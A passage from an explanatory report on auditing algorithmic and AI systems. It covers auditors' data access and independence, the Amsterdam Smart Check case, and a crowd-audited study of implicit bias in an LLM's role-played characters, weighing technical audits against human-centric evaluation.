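That investigation also shows that an audit's independence depends on access to data. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, though they saw no sign of tampering and the totals largely matched the city's internal reports. For the sickness-benefit tool, an outside auditor could use the same arrangement and ask a regulator to watch the agency run the tests.

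New York tries to keep auditors independent by disqualifying anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, or who works for or has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. An auditor who wants repeat business may still hesitate to publish bad results. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This doesn't prove that the auditor was biased, because employers may not publish audits that their tools failed.

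The access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to know. Diakopoulos regards entering inputs and seeing the outputs as the minimum, but says this isn't always enough. For example, access to a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, helps an auditor find out whether further training would undo the model's safeguards. An auditor may also need several companies to cooperate, because the company that sells a product often builds it on another company's model.

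Smart Check doesn't allow a fair comparison of the cost and speed of technical audits and human-centric evaluation. The Participation Council gave its advice after three meetings, while the city spent about four years and half a million euros on the whole project, but most of that effort would have gone into building the system as well as auditing it. The city could rerun its tests on a new version of the model. The council stopped engaging with the project after six months, so it wasn't available to assess the corrected model.

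### Studies that applied both approaches to one system

Few studies apply both approaches to the same system. Pranav and colleagues ran their community workshop without a technical audit for comparison. NIST's ARIA pilot ran scripted tests and field tests on the same applications, and Rezk and colleagues had both relevance scores and participants' views for one search engine. Neither project set out to count the faults that one approach found and the other missed.

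Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) began *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* with a technical audit of GPT-5.4, which they instructed to play invented people of different races, gender identities and political views. Twenty characters from each group chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse.

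The researchers measured the demographic parity difference, which is the highest rate at which any group chose an action minus the lowest. If 16 of 20 characters in one group and 8 of 20 in another chose to call the nurse, the difference would be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. They collected 506 situations with statistically significant differences. They had searched for such situations and rewritten many that showed no difference, so the number doesn't measure how common bias is.

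They then asked 500 US adults to compare pairs drawn from 306 of these situations and choose which one more urgently needed a review for bias. Across 8,010 choices, participants prioritized situations that were relevant to many people, had high stakes, or had every character in a group making the same choice. The size of the difference mattered less, so an auditor who ranked the situations by that difference alone would have put them in a different order.

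Participants also noticed meanings that weren't apparent from the numbers. In one situation, the characters decided whether to stop by a visitors' tent at a fishing tournament. One participant objected that their choices made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people.

But participants often judged a difference by whether it matched their own stereotypes. Female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant thought this made women look too fearful, while another considered it realistic. If enough people find a stereotype believable, a review that follows their priorities will examine it last. An auditor could still examine the measured differences, which is a good reason to keep all of them on the list, however the crowd ranks them.

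The study has limits as a comparison. Participants saw only statistically significant differences, so they never had to weigh a large difference against a trivial one, which may have made size seem less important than it is. They also couldn't look for failures themselves, so the study can't show whether they would have found problems the technical audit missed. The human evaluation was less expensive than the technical work. Participants received $3 each, or $1,500 in total, while the researchers stopped generating new situations because it had become too expensive.

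A direct comparison would need two teams with equal budgets to assess the same system. For the sickness-benefit tool, one team could analyse past decisions while the other worked with claimants and case handlers. A third group, unaware of which team had reported each fault, could then check whether the faults were real and how much harm they did.
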